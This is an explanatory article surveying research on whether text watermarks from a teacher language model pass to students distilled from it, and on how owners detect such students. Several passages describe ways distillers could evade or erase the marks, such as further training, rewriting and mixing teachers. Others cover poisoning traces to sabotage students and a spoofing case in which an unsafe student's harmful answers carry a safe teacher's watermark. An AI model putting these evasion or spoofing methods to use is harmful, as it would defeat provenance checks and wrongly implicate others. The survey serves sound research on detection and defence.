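Students learn watermarks better with more training. Gu and colleagues varied the amount from 5 to 164 million tokens, and the p-values kept falling without levelling off. When they trained the *k* = 2 student on probabilities for five times as long, its median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012. They conclude that light watermarks can be learned, but inefficiently.

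Mixing keys makes the watermark harder to detect in a student. When the teacher marked half the samples with one key and half with another, the *k* = 1 student learned both marks, but the p-values rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.01 and 0.03. The researchers suggest using multiple keys as a defence against imitators, but this would also weaken an owner's evidence for catching a student later.

### A passage and a model

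A student with a p-value of 0.1 is a failure for Gu and colleagues' purpose, but it would be easy to catch in the kind of test that Sander and colleagues ran. If it kept up a green share of 29% over 10,000 tokens, *z* would be about 9.2 and the p-value about 10⁻²⁰. Someone who holds a single anonymous passage can't ask the student for more text. The experiments therefore agree even where their p-values are far apart. A window of two gives the student a real bias toward green tokens, but the bias is too weak to detect in a paragraph.

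Later work has found marks that students learn from less text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) puts the watermark in the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The altered model favours green tokens whenever the text activates certain experts. The paper trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has no experts, on about 20 million tokens from each of two such teachers. The detector flagged 79.2% of one student's texts and 81.1% of the other's, against 1.4% and 1.3% for students of the unmarked teachers. The contexts that activate an expert probably recur much more often than any one pair of words, which would explain why so little text was enough. The students' perplexity was about a fifth worse than their teachers'.

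*MarkTune* (2025) reports that another watermark in the weights largely survived when a student was trained on the teacher's probabilities. Detection fell from 98.2% for the teacher to 91.6% for a student of the same size and architecture. The experiment didn't cover smaller students, which distillation usually produces.

### Further training wears the habit away

Gu and colleagues took the students trained on probabilities and continued training them on ordinary web text for up to 2,500 steps (about 41 million tokens). The watermark disappeared from the students' passages, and the researchers left open the problem of making a learned watermark last.

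Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, measured how quickly further training removes the watermark and whether other common changes to the student do too. They used Gu and colleagues' method to train a Llama 2 7B student to write with the green-list watermark (*k* = 1, δ = 2), and set the detector to accept 5% false alarms. The detector flagged 99% of the unaltered student's passages. Storing the weights at lower precision or deleting up to half of them barely changed this figure. Averaging the student's weights equally with the original model's lowered it to 50%. Training the student further on web text lowered it to 35% after 500 steps and 22% after 2,500.

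Training on mathematics problems weakened the mark less, leaving 55% after 2,500 steps, but this was measured on news articles. The mark faded faster on mathematical text. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) saw a similar split in *OpenStamp* after training a watermarked student to follow instructions. The detector, now allowing 1% false alarms, still caught 95% of the student's news passages but only 9% of its answers to instructions, though the 9% varied widely between runs. A distiller who wants a chatbot would therefore lose most of the mark in the text that customers see.

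A student's watermark lasts longer through later training if the student first learned from more watermarked text. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-type model on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of further training on web text, the detector caught 63% of its passages at a 1% false alarm rate, against 47% for the model trained on the usual amount. When the later training was on mathematics, the figures were 81% and 48%. A third model, which learned from watermarked probabilities from the very start of its training, reached 91% after training on mathematics. The researchers guess that it kept the watermark because it had never been trained on ordinary text before.

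Distilling a watermark into a model can also make the model less capable. *WAPITI* (2024) tried using distillation to watermark models fine-tuned for tasks such as mathematics, and the models lost much of their skill at those tasks. One reason was that the watermarked mathematics text was worse than the original training data.

All these figures count marks in single passages, so they don't show that the weights have lost the trace. The trace in Sander and colleagues' student survived retraining. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which students of a watermarked reasoning model were trained further on unmarked reasoning text. With a window of one and 1% false alarms, counting marked tokens in about a million tokens of each student's output detected the watermark in 15% of the students. Running the teacher's texts through the same students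 detected it in 82%. This second test used the exact texts the students had trained on, which an owner could rarely identify. Still, further training seems to hide the mark from outsiders well before it removes it.

### The mark passes and the safeguard does not

If a student can write text with the teacher's watermark, readers may blame the teacher for what the student writes. Gu and colleagues tested this with Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Meta had trained to refuse dangerous requests. They distilled it, with the green-list watermark on (*k* = 1, δ = 2), into Alpaca-7B, which had no comparable safety training. They then asked both models 200 harmful questions and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer would enable harm.

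The teacher gave harmful answers 0% of the time and the student 71%. The student's harmful answers carried the teacher's watermark, with a median p-value of 0.002 at a median length of 593 tokens.

Alpaca already gave harmful answers 80% of the time before it was trained on the teacher's text, so distillation didn't remove a safeguard from it; the teacher's safeguard barely transferred. The watermark affects nearly every sentence the teacher writes, whatever the subject, so a student can learn it from answers to everyday instructions. Those answers teach a student very little about what to refuse, because the safeguard appears only when somebody asks for dangerous help. Missing refusals are therefore not a sign that a suspected copy learned from a different model.

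Any single answer gave only moderate evidence that the teacher wrote it. A p-value of 0.002 over 593 tokens means about 30% green tokens, far short of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold. On stretches of 200 tokens the evidence was weaker, with a median p-value of 0.04. But an accuser can combine answers, and ten typical ones would give a *z* of about 9, which would look like proof that the teacher wrote them.

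The p-value is still valid here. A low one rules out coincidence, but either the teacher or one of its students could have written the text.

*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2024) describes a way to tell a student's watermarked text from the teacher's. The teacher favours green tokens after every window, while a student does so only after windows that appeared often enough in its training data. The test therefore measures the correlation between how green the tokens are and how common each phrase is. It estimates how common a phrase is from a large collection of web pages, because the student's training set is unknown. The teacher's own text also shows some correlation, because common phrases often leave only one possible next word, and the watermark then has no effect. To correct for this, the owner gives the teacher the first 25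 tokens of the suspect text, lets it write its own continuation, and compares the correlations in the two texts.

With the threshold set so that 1% of genuine texts would fail, the test identified 48% of 500-token texts by Pythia students as imitations at *k* = 1 and 57% at *k* = 2. At 1,000 tokens it identified 86% and 91%, and at 2,000 tokens all of them. A company whose teacher model was blamed for one 593-token answer would thus have about an even chance of clearing itself, and a much better chance if the accuser produced several answers. The method is not guaranteed to work against a student trained to avoid the pattern, and a similar pattern appears in text from other imitation techniques that reconstruct the green lists without training a model. The test also requires the key, so outsiders would have to trust the accused company's own calculation.

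### Watermarks that cannot be learned

Cryptographers have tried to define watermarks that nobody could imitate. The survey *SoK* (2024) defines one such property, undetectability, to mean that no efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, even if it chooses its own questions. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) argues that any watermark with some distortion is detectable, including familiar ones such as the green list and Aaronson's. It also proves that an undetectable scheme based on probabilistic automata exists under certain conditions, if a version of the "learning parity with noise" problem is hard. In that problem, a program has to recover a hidden rule from examples, some of which are wrong.

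If a teacher's watermark is undetectable, a student has no general watermarking habit to learn from it. Ordinary training rewards the student for predicting the teacher's next token better. If knowledge of the watermark improved those predictions on new text, anyone could detect the watermark by training a student and measuring the improvement, so the watermark would not be undetectable. The student could still memorise whole passages with the watermark inside them.

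*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes a watermark that is designed to be impossible to forge. No efficient program that has seen a set of the teacher's outputs can produce text that passes the detector unless the text closely resembles one of those outputs. Training a student is an efficient program, so if a student's answer passes, the teacher wrote something very similar. A companion method can recover the original passage from the answer. Lin and colleagues present this as strong evidence for a claim of distillation. The watermark would also protect a teacher against the false blame in Gu and colleagues' experiment, because a harmful answer unlike any the teacher gave couldn't pass the detector.

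An unforgeable watermark makes it harder for an owner to catch distillers. The test would not flag a student that absorbed the teacher's skills from millions of answers without memorising any of them. A student that learns to favour green-list words can incriminate its teacher, but the same habit lets the owner find the student, and an unforgeable watermark prevents both. Lin and colleagues' construction also covers only substitutions, so its guarantee may not apply to a student that repeats a memorised passage with words added or dropped.

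## The kind of watermark Gemini and Claude use, tested on reasoning traces

The green-list watermark shifts a model's probabilities at almost every token, which is a drawback for a company whose product is the text. Google and Anthropic chose distortion-free watermarks, which leave the probability of each next token unchanged when averaged over keys. Google built its scheme, SynthID-Text, into the Gemini chatbots in 2024. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the company believed it was the first to deploy a text watermark at that scale. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would carry a version of the same scheme.

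A student can still learn such a watermark because the teacher keeps using the same key. The selection rule in Gumbel-max, the simplest scheme, shows how strong the resulting preferences are.

### Gumbel-max and the fixed key

Gumbel-max is the watermark by Aaronson and Kirchner that Gu and colleagues and the Llama experiment also tested. It replaces the random numbers that a sampling program would normally use. For each candidate token *v*, the program feeds the token, the last *k* tokens and the secret key into a function that returns a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. The number looks random, but the same inputs always give the same number. If the model gives *v* the probability $p_v$, the program picks the token with the largest value of

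$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of 0.5 each. The key gives "grey" 0.9 and "overcast" 0.2. Then "grey" scores 0.9² = 0.81, "overcast" scores 0.2² = 0.04, and the program writes "grey".

Over many keys, this rule chooses each token $v$ with probability $p_v$. The token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$ is also the one with the smallest $-\ln(R_v)/p_v$. When $R_v$ is uniformly random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for a bus that arrives at random, $p_v$ times an hour on average. The chance that a given bus arrives first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which equals $p_v$ because the probabilities sum to 1. With a new key for every choice, "grey" and "overcast" would each be chosen half the time.

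If a company uses one key, the numbers after "cold and" stay at 0.9 for "grey" and 0.2 for "overcast". The watermark then picks "grey" every time, even in texts where the model prefers "overcast", as long as "grey" keeps a probability above about 6%. If this window appears a hundred times in the teacher's answers, the student is trained on "grey" a hundred times, whereas an unmarked teacher would have written it about fifty times.

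Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the same pair of words and points out that the watermark doesn't make Claude favour either one in general. That is true, because the key favours "overcast" after other windows. But a student model learns which word follows each window, and after a given window the choices are skewed toward one word.

*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies key collisions, which happen when the same key and the same window come up again. A watermark can preserve the probability of any single answer and still distort a collection of answers, such as the one a distiller trains on, because the choices in different answers are correlated. The paper proves that every watermark distorts such a collection once collisions occur, and that the less it does so, the weaker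 its signal, so a watermark that caused no distortion at all would be undetectable.

The owner could avoid collisions by using a new key for each answer, but then the detector would have to try every key on every text. If an unmarked text has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the test for any one key, it has about a 63% chance of passing at least one test when there are a million keys.

To test a text, the detector recomputes $R$ for each token and adds up $-\ln(1-R)$. Tokens in unmarked text score 1 on average. In the example, "grey" scores 2.3 and "overcast" would have scored 0.2. When two words are equally likely, the one the model writes scores 1.5 on average. When only one word is reasonable, the average stays at 1, so this mark, like the green list, is faint where the text leaves little choice.

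### SynthID-Text's tournament

With Gumbel-max, the same prompt always gets the same answer, and a repeated window can make the model loop. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which keeps some true randomness by holding a tournament between candidate tokens.

In each round, the key and the preceding tokens assign every token a 0 or a 1. Two candidates are drawn from the model's probabilities, and a 1 beats a 0, with ties settled at random. The winner then faces the winner of another match, with new values. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each start at 50%. If the first round gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" loses only when both candidates are "overcast", so its probability rises to 75%. A second round that also favours "grey" raises it to about 94%, while one that favours "overcast" lowers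 it to about 56%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely. Under any one key, the same preceding tokens strongly favour one word, but the other is sometimes chosen.

*TextSeal*, the 2026 watermark from Meta, solves the same problem differently. It uses Gumbel-max with two keys and picks one at random for each token, the first with 90% probability. The detector scores each token under both keys and weights the scores 0.9 and 0.1. When annotators compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, they preferred the TextSeal version 643 times and the unmarked version 620 times, and had no majority preference in the rest. A distiller reading the answers would therefore be unlikely to notice the mark.

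### Five thousand mathematics problems

The distillation test in *TextSeal* used reasoning traces, the long step-by-step workings a reasoning model writes before its answer. Distillers value them because they show a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was itself distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and the student was Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers chose 5,000 mathematics problems that the student couldn't yet solve. The teacher wrote four sets of solutions to them, one without a watermark and one each with Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text (ten rounds). Each watermark used a three-token window. As a careful distiller would, the researchers kept only traces that finished, reached the right answer and didn't repeat a passage three times. They trained one student on each set for three passes through the data.

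They looked for the mark by applying the reading mode from the Llama experiment to the traces each student had trained on. Removing repeats left between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens per student. They tested each student's skill on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school math word problems. The last column gives the exponent of the p-value.

| Watermark | Traces kept | Student's GSM8K accuracy | Exponent for the student |
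|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | −24.8 |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | −35.8 |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | −13.5 |
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | – |

The student scored 64.5% before training, so every set of traces improved it considerably. The filter removed about 400 more traces from the Gumbel-max set than from the others because Gumbel-max's fixed choices sent the teacher into loops.

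All three watermarks passed to the students, but how they compare is less certain. TextSeal's student was trained on more traces than Gumbel-max's. TextSeal also benefited from entropy weighting, which gives more weight to tokens where the model was unsure what to write next and the key therefore had more influence. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,991 traces for each scheme, and again with about 15.1 million characters for each, detection stayed strong for all three, but Gumbel-max now left the strongest signal. The students' accuracy ranged from 77.7% to 81.0% with equal traces and from 77.6% to 79.7% with equal characters. With 1,319 questions, chance can easily produce gaps of two or three points, so there is no sign that a watermark made the traces less useful for training.

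The strength of the TextSeal result is also uncertain. When the researchers compared several ways of weighting tokens, the p-value for TextSeal's student was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ with the best weighting and 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ with none. The table's −35.8, a base-10 logarithm, also comes from the best weighting, and the descriptions of the two tests match, but its p-value is more than 70 orders of magnitude larger than 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The two values can't both describe the same run. Either value rules out chance, so the mark did transfer, but the exact exponents aren't very reliable.

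SynthID-Text, the scheme closest to the ones in commercial use, left the weakest trace in the table. Its p-value of 10⁻¹³·⁵ is still strong evidence, but reaching it took about two million scored tokens. For Gumbel-max, the table's figure implies that the student's tokens scored less than 1.01 on average, compared with 1 for a model not trained on watermarked text. A bias that small would be undetectable in 10,000 tokens.

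Conditions in this experiment also favored detection. The researchers had the student's weights and the exact traces it was trained on, as in the open, supervised case of the Llama experiment, and all of those traces were watermarked. The experiment therefore didn't show whether an owner could identify a student if it were available only through an API, if the owner lacked the training traces, or if only part of the training data were watermarked.

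### A tester with only the student's answers

Chang and colleagues, also at Meta and with several of the same researchers, tested these harder conditions in October 2026. They used the same teacher and, by default, the same student, which they trained on 1,900 marked traces. Their tester could interact with the student only by sending prompts and reading its answers. The tester didn't have the training traces but could ask the teacher for new ones.

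Sander and colleagues tested for a watermark by counting the tokens in the student's answers that the key favours. Chang and colleagues found that this test mostly fails when the watermark uses a window of three tokens, because the same window seldom recurs.

Their own method looks for the mark in the direction of learning. When a model trains on a text, its weights move a little in whatever direction makes that text more likely, and this direction is called the gradient. The method compares the gradients that different texts produce in one small public model, called the probe. It works as follows:

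1. Collect the suspect's answers to about 1,900 prompts and compute the average gradient they produce in the probe.
2. Have the teacher write answers to other prompts under its real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers. Compute the average gradient for each key.
3. Remove from all these gradients whatever the answers of 43 unmarked public models have in common, such as the directions that come from writing about mathematics at all.
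4. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients point the same way as the suspect's.

If the suspect model never learned from the teacher's marked text, the real key is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-value is its rank divided by 1,000. The method doesn't need any window to recur exactly, because every token contributes to the gradient.

Chang and colleagues trained 50 students for each watermark, with a window of three and all the traces watermarked. The table shows how many students each test detected with the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. The green list used γ = 0.5 and δ = 2.

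| Watermark | Counting tokens | Counting with entropy weighting | Comparing gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 10% | 18% | 100% |
| TextSeal | 8% | 24% | 98% |
| SynthID-Text | 8% | 22% | 96% |
| Green list | 2% | 10% | 68% |

For SynthID-Text, this is a large improvement on the older test. It also shows that distortion-free watermarks are at least as easy to detect in a student as the green-list watermark, which changes the teacher's probabilities.

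The method's success depends heavily on the share of the distiller's training traces that are marked. Chang and colleagues varied that share among the 1,900 traces and filled the rest with unmarked traces from the same teacher. When at least 75% were marked, the gradient test caught more than 90% of students, but at 10% or less it did no better than chance. In the Llama experiment, 10% had been enough for a tester with only the student's answers, but that experiment used a two-token window, and 10% meant 10,000 marked pairs rather than 190 traces. A distiller who takes traces from several competing teachers could make each one's share too small for this test to detect.

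The tester also has to guess which subject the distiller wanted the student to learn. All the students had learned from one collection of mathematics problems. The gradient test caught 83% of them when the tester asked new questions from that collection under a different system prompt. It caught 38% with questions from another mathematics collection, 10% with GSM8K, 4% with programming tasks and 1% with ordinary chat, which is the same as the false-alarm rate. A negative result on chat questions is therefore almost no evidence against distillation if the model may have learned only mathematics from the teacher.

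The students were trained with LoRA, the technique behind the Q-LoRA used in the Llama experiment. LoRA trains a set of added parameters, and detection depended heavily on the size of that set, called the rank. The test caught 16% of students at rank 16 and all of them at rank 512. Sampling the teacher at a lower temperature also makes distillation harder to detect. At a temperature of 0.5, the gradient test caught 51% of students and token counting caught 2%.

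Compressing the student's weights to eight bits left detection almost unchanged. Further reinforcement learning also had little effect, and the test still caught at least 93% of students afterward. But further training on unmarked code and science traces hid the mark from the gradient test, as it had from token counting. The gradient test's detection rate fell to 1%, while reading mode on the original traces still found the mark in 95% of those students. The researchers saw the same difference between the two tests when another model rewrote the teacher's traces before training. In both cases, an owner who can't get the weights loses the evidence.

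Across 24 kinds of student, from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, the gradient test caught 65% and token counting caught 7%. The gradient test mostly missed students that had failed to learn the mathematics, so there would be little reason to accuse them of distillation. One exception was a version of Google's Gemma 2, on which token counting did better at every window length.

A positive result from this test is also much weaker evidence than the tiny p-values above, because with 999 decoys the p-value can't go below 0.001. As in the Llama experiment, a particular key can also raise false alarms more often than it should. When the researchers checked every key against text from unmarked models, with the threshold set at 5%, the typical key raised false alarms 4.3% of the time, but the worst one, at a window of three, did so 26% of the time.

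Both experiments omit two common kinds of distillation. The first is training on reasoning traces reconstructed from summaries. Many companies now hide their models' full reasoning and show customers only a summary, which a distiller can have another model expand into a complete trace. That other model chooses most of the words, so the teacher's watermark is probably lost. The second is training a student on a teacher's scores.

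### Claude's mark and the EU duty behind it

Anthropic adopted its watermark to comply with the law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer AI systems there to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. Anthropic and about 190 others have signed a code of practice on how to do so. Anthropic marks Claude's text everywhere because, it says, "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". The mark also covers the API and the cloud services that resell Claude, so a distiller who collects Claude's answers in any country now collects marked text.

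Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that older models had until 2 December to comply and that OpenAI was concentrating on images and audio. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists marked models going back to Claude Opus 3. Anthropic warns that text from six of them may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings. Distillers often change these settings, and they can choose which model to query.

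According to Anthropic, a positive result from its detector means that Claude was probably involved with a text at some point, but it doesn't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because the passage may be too short or someone may have rewritten it. Facts and code carry little of the watermark. Anthropic also says the watermark holds no information about the user, so it can't reveal which account collected the data, unlike the customer-specific messages in the Llama experiment. For now, only regulators, researchers, journalists and some other approved organisations can use the detector.

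All of this concerns texts, and Anthropic has published no test for whether a model learned from Claude, although it holds the key that such a test would need. Anthropic says its detector can't identify text from another company's AI, which would have a different key or none. A model trained on Claude's output could be an exception, since it may have picked up some of the preferences that Claude's key creates. How often the detector would mistake its text for Claude's depends mainly on the length of the watermark window, the number of preceding words that affect each word choice. Anthropic has said only that each choice depends on "a few words that come before".

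## Marks designed to be learned by the student

The green list, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text watermarks were designed to make texts recognisable, and a student learns them only by accident. Design choices that work well for marking texts can even prevent a student from learning the watermark, as the longer windows did in the Llama experiment.

An experiment on robots shows the same conflict. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) describes a mark in the random noise from which a robot-control model generates its movements. The mark leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged, so a student that imitates the movements has no lasting pattern to learn. Detection on such students scored 0.50 and 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Students did learn a cruder mark, in which the robot's current state picks one of a few fixed biases, and detection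 rose to between 0.74 and 0.87. But with this mark the noise was no longer exactly normally distributed, and the mark lacked the large supply of keys that made the first one hard to forge.

Two methods from 2026 are designed around what a student will learn. Antidistillation fingerprinting chooses the teacher's words for their effect on a student that trains on them. Radioactive Feedback marks a teacher that only grades the student's answers.

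### From spoiling a student to marking it

Antidistillation fingerprinting grew out of a method of sabotage. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, wanted a teacher whose reasoning traces would be useless for training. The teacher's owner can't know which model a distiller will train, so Savani and colleagues use a proxy, a small public model that stands in for the student. For every possible next token *t*, they ask how much the proxy's error on a set of test problems would rise if it took one small training step on that token. For a very small step, the answer is proportional to

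$$\Delta_t = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log p(t \mid x;\theta_P) \big\rangle$$

where $\theta_P$ stands for the proxy's weights, $\ell$ for its error and *x* for the text so far. One gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the other is the direction in which training on *t* moves the weights. If the two point the same way, training on *t* does harm. The sampling program adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to the teacher's log-probability for each token, so harmful tokens become more likely, and λ sets the strength.

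Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the inner product is symmetric, so it also measures how much a token's log-probability rises when the proxy's weights move slightly in the harmful direction. The owner therefore stores a copy of the proxy with its weights shifted that way. Running the original and the shifted copy once each gives $\Delta_t$ for the whole vocabulary.

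On mathematics problems, training on these traces lowered the student's accuracy below its level before distillation, while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its text more random, did the same harm only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

The traces themselves got worse, though. One trace answering a question about a painter's monthly sales repeated the word "fiber" over and over, included an apology that the model only handled XML-RPC requests, and then gave the correct total. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the method is strong enough to hamper students, it "often produces unnatural or incoherent text". *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports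 that most of the harm to students disappears if the distiller follows up with reinforcement learning.

However, the method allows $\ell$ to be any quantity that an owner wants to increase in the student, not just an error. Xu and colleagues, who include several of the inventors of antidistillation sampling, chose the share of green tokens.

### Which word teaches the most

Let $q_i$ be the probability that the proxy gives to token *i*. Its green share at this position is

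$$L = \sum_{i\ \text{green}} q_i$$

Xu and colleagues want the teacher to favour the tokens that would raise *L* most in a student trained on them. They work with the logits instead of the shifted copy, because the green list changes with every window and each new list would need its own gradient.

Raising the logit of token *i* by a tiny amount changes *L* at the rate $q_i(\mathbf{1}[i\ \text{green}] - L)$, where the bracket is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Training on token *t* raises the logit of *t* and lowers every logit in proportion to that token's probability. Multiplying the two effects and adding them up over the vocabulary gives the change in the green share:

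$$q_t(\mathbf{1}[t\ \text{green}] - L) \;-\; \sum_i q_i^2(\mathbf{1}[i\ \text{green}] - L)$$

The sum on the right is the same whichever token the teacher picks. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing after the softmax, so the sum can go, which leaves

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbf{1}[t\ \text{green}] - L)$$

Suppose that after "She parked the" the proxy gives "car" 0.6, "van" 0.3 and "truck" 0.1, and only "van" is green. Then *L* is 0.3, and the adjustments are

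- car: 0.6 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.18
- van: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.21
- truck: 0.1 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.03

Both "car" and "truck" are red, but the penalty on "car" is six times as large. If the dropped sum is restored, training on "truck" even raises the green share slightly, because it takes probability from "car" faster than from "van".

The derivation assumes that training can move every logit equally easily and without changing the others. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds exactly if the proxy trains only its last layer. In a student that also trains other layers, the logits of words with similar meanings presumably move together, so the formula is an approximation.

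Unlike the new rule, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' ordinary green list adds the same δ to every green token, however implausible the token is at that point. If one red token has 99% of the probability and one green token has the remaining 1%, the green list with δ = 5 makes the teacher write the green token 60% of the time. The new rule at λ = 64 does so about 3% of the time, assuming that teacher and proxy agree and the temperature is 1. After "She parked the", however, both rules make the teacher write "van" more than 98% of the time. At these strengths, the two teachers had about the same accuracy on GSM8K, roughly 80%. Some of the green-list teacher's lost accuracy comes from forced errors that a student is unlikely to learn.

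The extra computing is modest. Xu and colleagues note in their conference slides that the sampler needs one additional run of the proxy for each token.

### Detection at equal quality

The test uses the cautious p-value from the first section, $\exp(-2n(g-\gamma)^2)$, where *g* is the green share over *n* contexts. Here γ = 0.5 and the window is two tokens. Over 10,000 contexts, a suspect model would need a green share of about 51.5% to reach p = 0.01.

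For mathematics and conversation, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The student was either Qwen2.5-3B, to represent an owner who had guessed the distiller's model correctly, or Llama-3.2-3B, to represent a wrong guess. The teacher answered all 7,473 GSM8K training problems and 8,192 prompts from OASST1, a collection of multi-turn conversations. For code, the teacher was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which solved 674 short programming problems from MBPP. A student with a different tokenizer can still be tested, because the test uses only the positions where both tokenizers split the text at the same place.

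Xu and colleagues then varied the strength of both marks and compared them at equal quality, measured by correct answers on GSM8K, working programs on MBPP, and, on OASST1, how natural the text was when scored with the unmarked teacher. When the tester lacked the training traces and used fresh ones, antidistillation fingerprinting gave lower p-values than the green list on all three. When the tester had the exact training traces, the difference was smaller. The two marks did about equally well on MBPP, and on GSM8K fingerprinting did better only if the student was the same model as the proxy.

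The main comparison is a p-value of 0.01 against 0.09 for the green list, at a single level of GSM8K accuracy that the paper doesn't state. That is an improvement, but it is still weak evidence, because an owner who tested a hundred innocent models could expect up to one of them to reach 0.01. The Llama experiment got much smaller p-values from a plain green list, but its students made three passes over about 14 million tokens, while the students here made one pass over fewer than 4 million.

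The "fresh" traces also made for easier test conditions than an owner would usually have. The teacher generated them from the same prompts the student had trained on, changing only the random numbers. Distillers don't publish their prompts, and Chang and colleagues' test for a three-token window lost most of its power when the questions came from a different collection.

In a separate set of runs, Xu and colleagues tested how often the method would detect a student. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times with a mark and 100 times without, at a strength that left the teacher right on 67% of GSM8K problems (66% for the green list). In the hardest case, with a Llama student behind an API and fresh traces, the method detected 55% of marked students at a threshold that no unmarked student crossed, compared with 24% for the green list.

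Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) point out on the poster for the same work that companies accused of distillation also lack a way to clear themselves. A test that catches 55% of students trained on marked traces can't do much for them, because if an accused model passes, the odds that it trained on those traces fall by only a little more than half.

### Half the answers wrong

A stronger mark makes the teacher perform worse. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that an owner would have the sampler apply the mark only for accounts that look like distillers. A distiller would then hold a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, so Xu and colleagues trained students on mixtures with different proportions of marked answers.

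This test ran antidistillation fingerprinting at a higher strength, λ = 256, at which the teacher solved 52% of the GSM8K problems. With the matching green list, at δ = 7, it solved 47%. The evidence of distillation weakened as the share of marked training data fell. Antidistillation fingerprinting gave stronger evidence than the green list at most shares, but neither method detected much at very small ones. When the tester had the exact training traces, both worked well even at low shares.

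Xu and colleagues also trained students by updating all the weights, for one pass and for three, and with two versions of Q-LoRA. Their fingerprint beat the green list each time. For students behind an API, the green list's average p-value (averaged on a log scale) was between 0.18 and 0.76 across all the training methods, which is no evidence of a watermark, even though the teacher got more than half its answers wrong.

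A drop to 52% is a heavy loss on school word problems. At a still higher strength, the teacher solved about 40%. One question asked what percentage of the flowers in a garden with 25 roses, 40 tulips and 35 daisies are not roses. The correct answer is 75%, but at that strength the teacher with the new fingerprint answered 28.63%, and the one with the green list answered 95%.

A distiller who checks answers, as the researchers did in the TextSeal experiment, would discard about half of the marked traces at λ = 256 and notice that one of its accounts had become much worse at arithmetic than the others. An honest customer whom the owner wrongly suspected would get bad answers. The gentler setting of 67% has the same problem to a lesser degree, so the fingerprint seems better suited to conversation, where many wordings are equally good, than to the reasoning that distillers mostly want. Xu and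 colleagues didn't continue training their marked students, so it is unknown whether this mark would survive the reinforcement learning that removed its predecessor.

### Habits instead of words

A mark can also be a behavior of the teacher rather than a pattern in its choice of tokens. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama-3.3-70B teacher a hidden instruction to end its answers with a follow-up question, and trained 63 small students under various conditions. When every training answer came from the instructed teacher, students based on Gemma asked such questions 89% as often as the teacher did, those based on OLMo 81% and those based on Qwen 45%. Students still clearly showed the habit when only about a fifth of the training answers had it. The mark is easy to see, however, and a distiller could remove it by cutting the last sentence from each answer. Yang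 and colleagues left such rewriting for later work.

All of these marks require the student to train on text the teacher wrote. If the teacher only grades the student's outputs, as Anthropic alleges Claude did for DeepSeek, the student trains on its own text, so a watermark in the teacher's text can't reach it. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., October 2026) showed that a mark can reach the student through the grades alone.

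They begin with a list of habits that have two sides, neither better than the other. A Python program can put its text in double or single quotes. The last paragraph of a mathematical solution can open with "Therefore" or "So". For each habit the teacher's owner registers a preferred side, written as $c = +1$ or $c = -1$, and the list of signs is the secret code. The teacher then grades each answer as follows:

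$$r = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,R]}\big(r_0 + \rho R\; e\; c\,\varphi\big)$$

Here $r_0$ is the ordinary score on a scale from 0 to *R*, and φ is +1 or −1 depending on which side of the habit the answer shows. The switch *e* is 1 if the answer shows a clear side and scored at least 60, and 0 otherwise. Clipping keeps the result between 0 and *R*. With *R* = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the shift is five points. If the code favours double quotes, a program with an ordinary score of 80 gets 85 with double quotes and 75 with single quotes, while a program with an ordinary score of 50 gets 50 either way. Each question involves only one habit.

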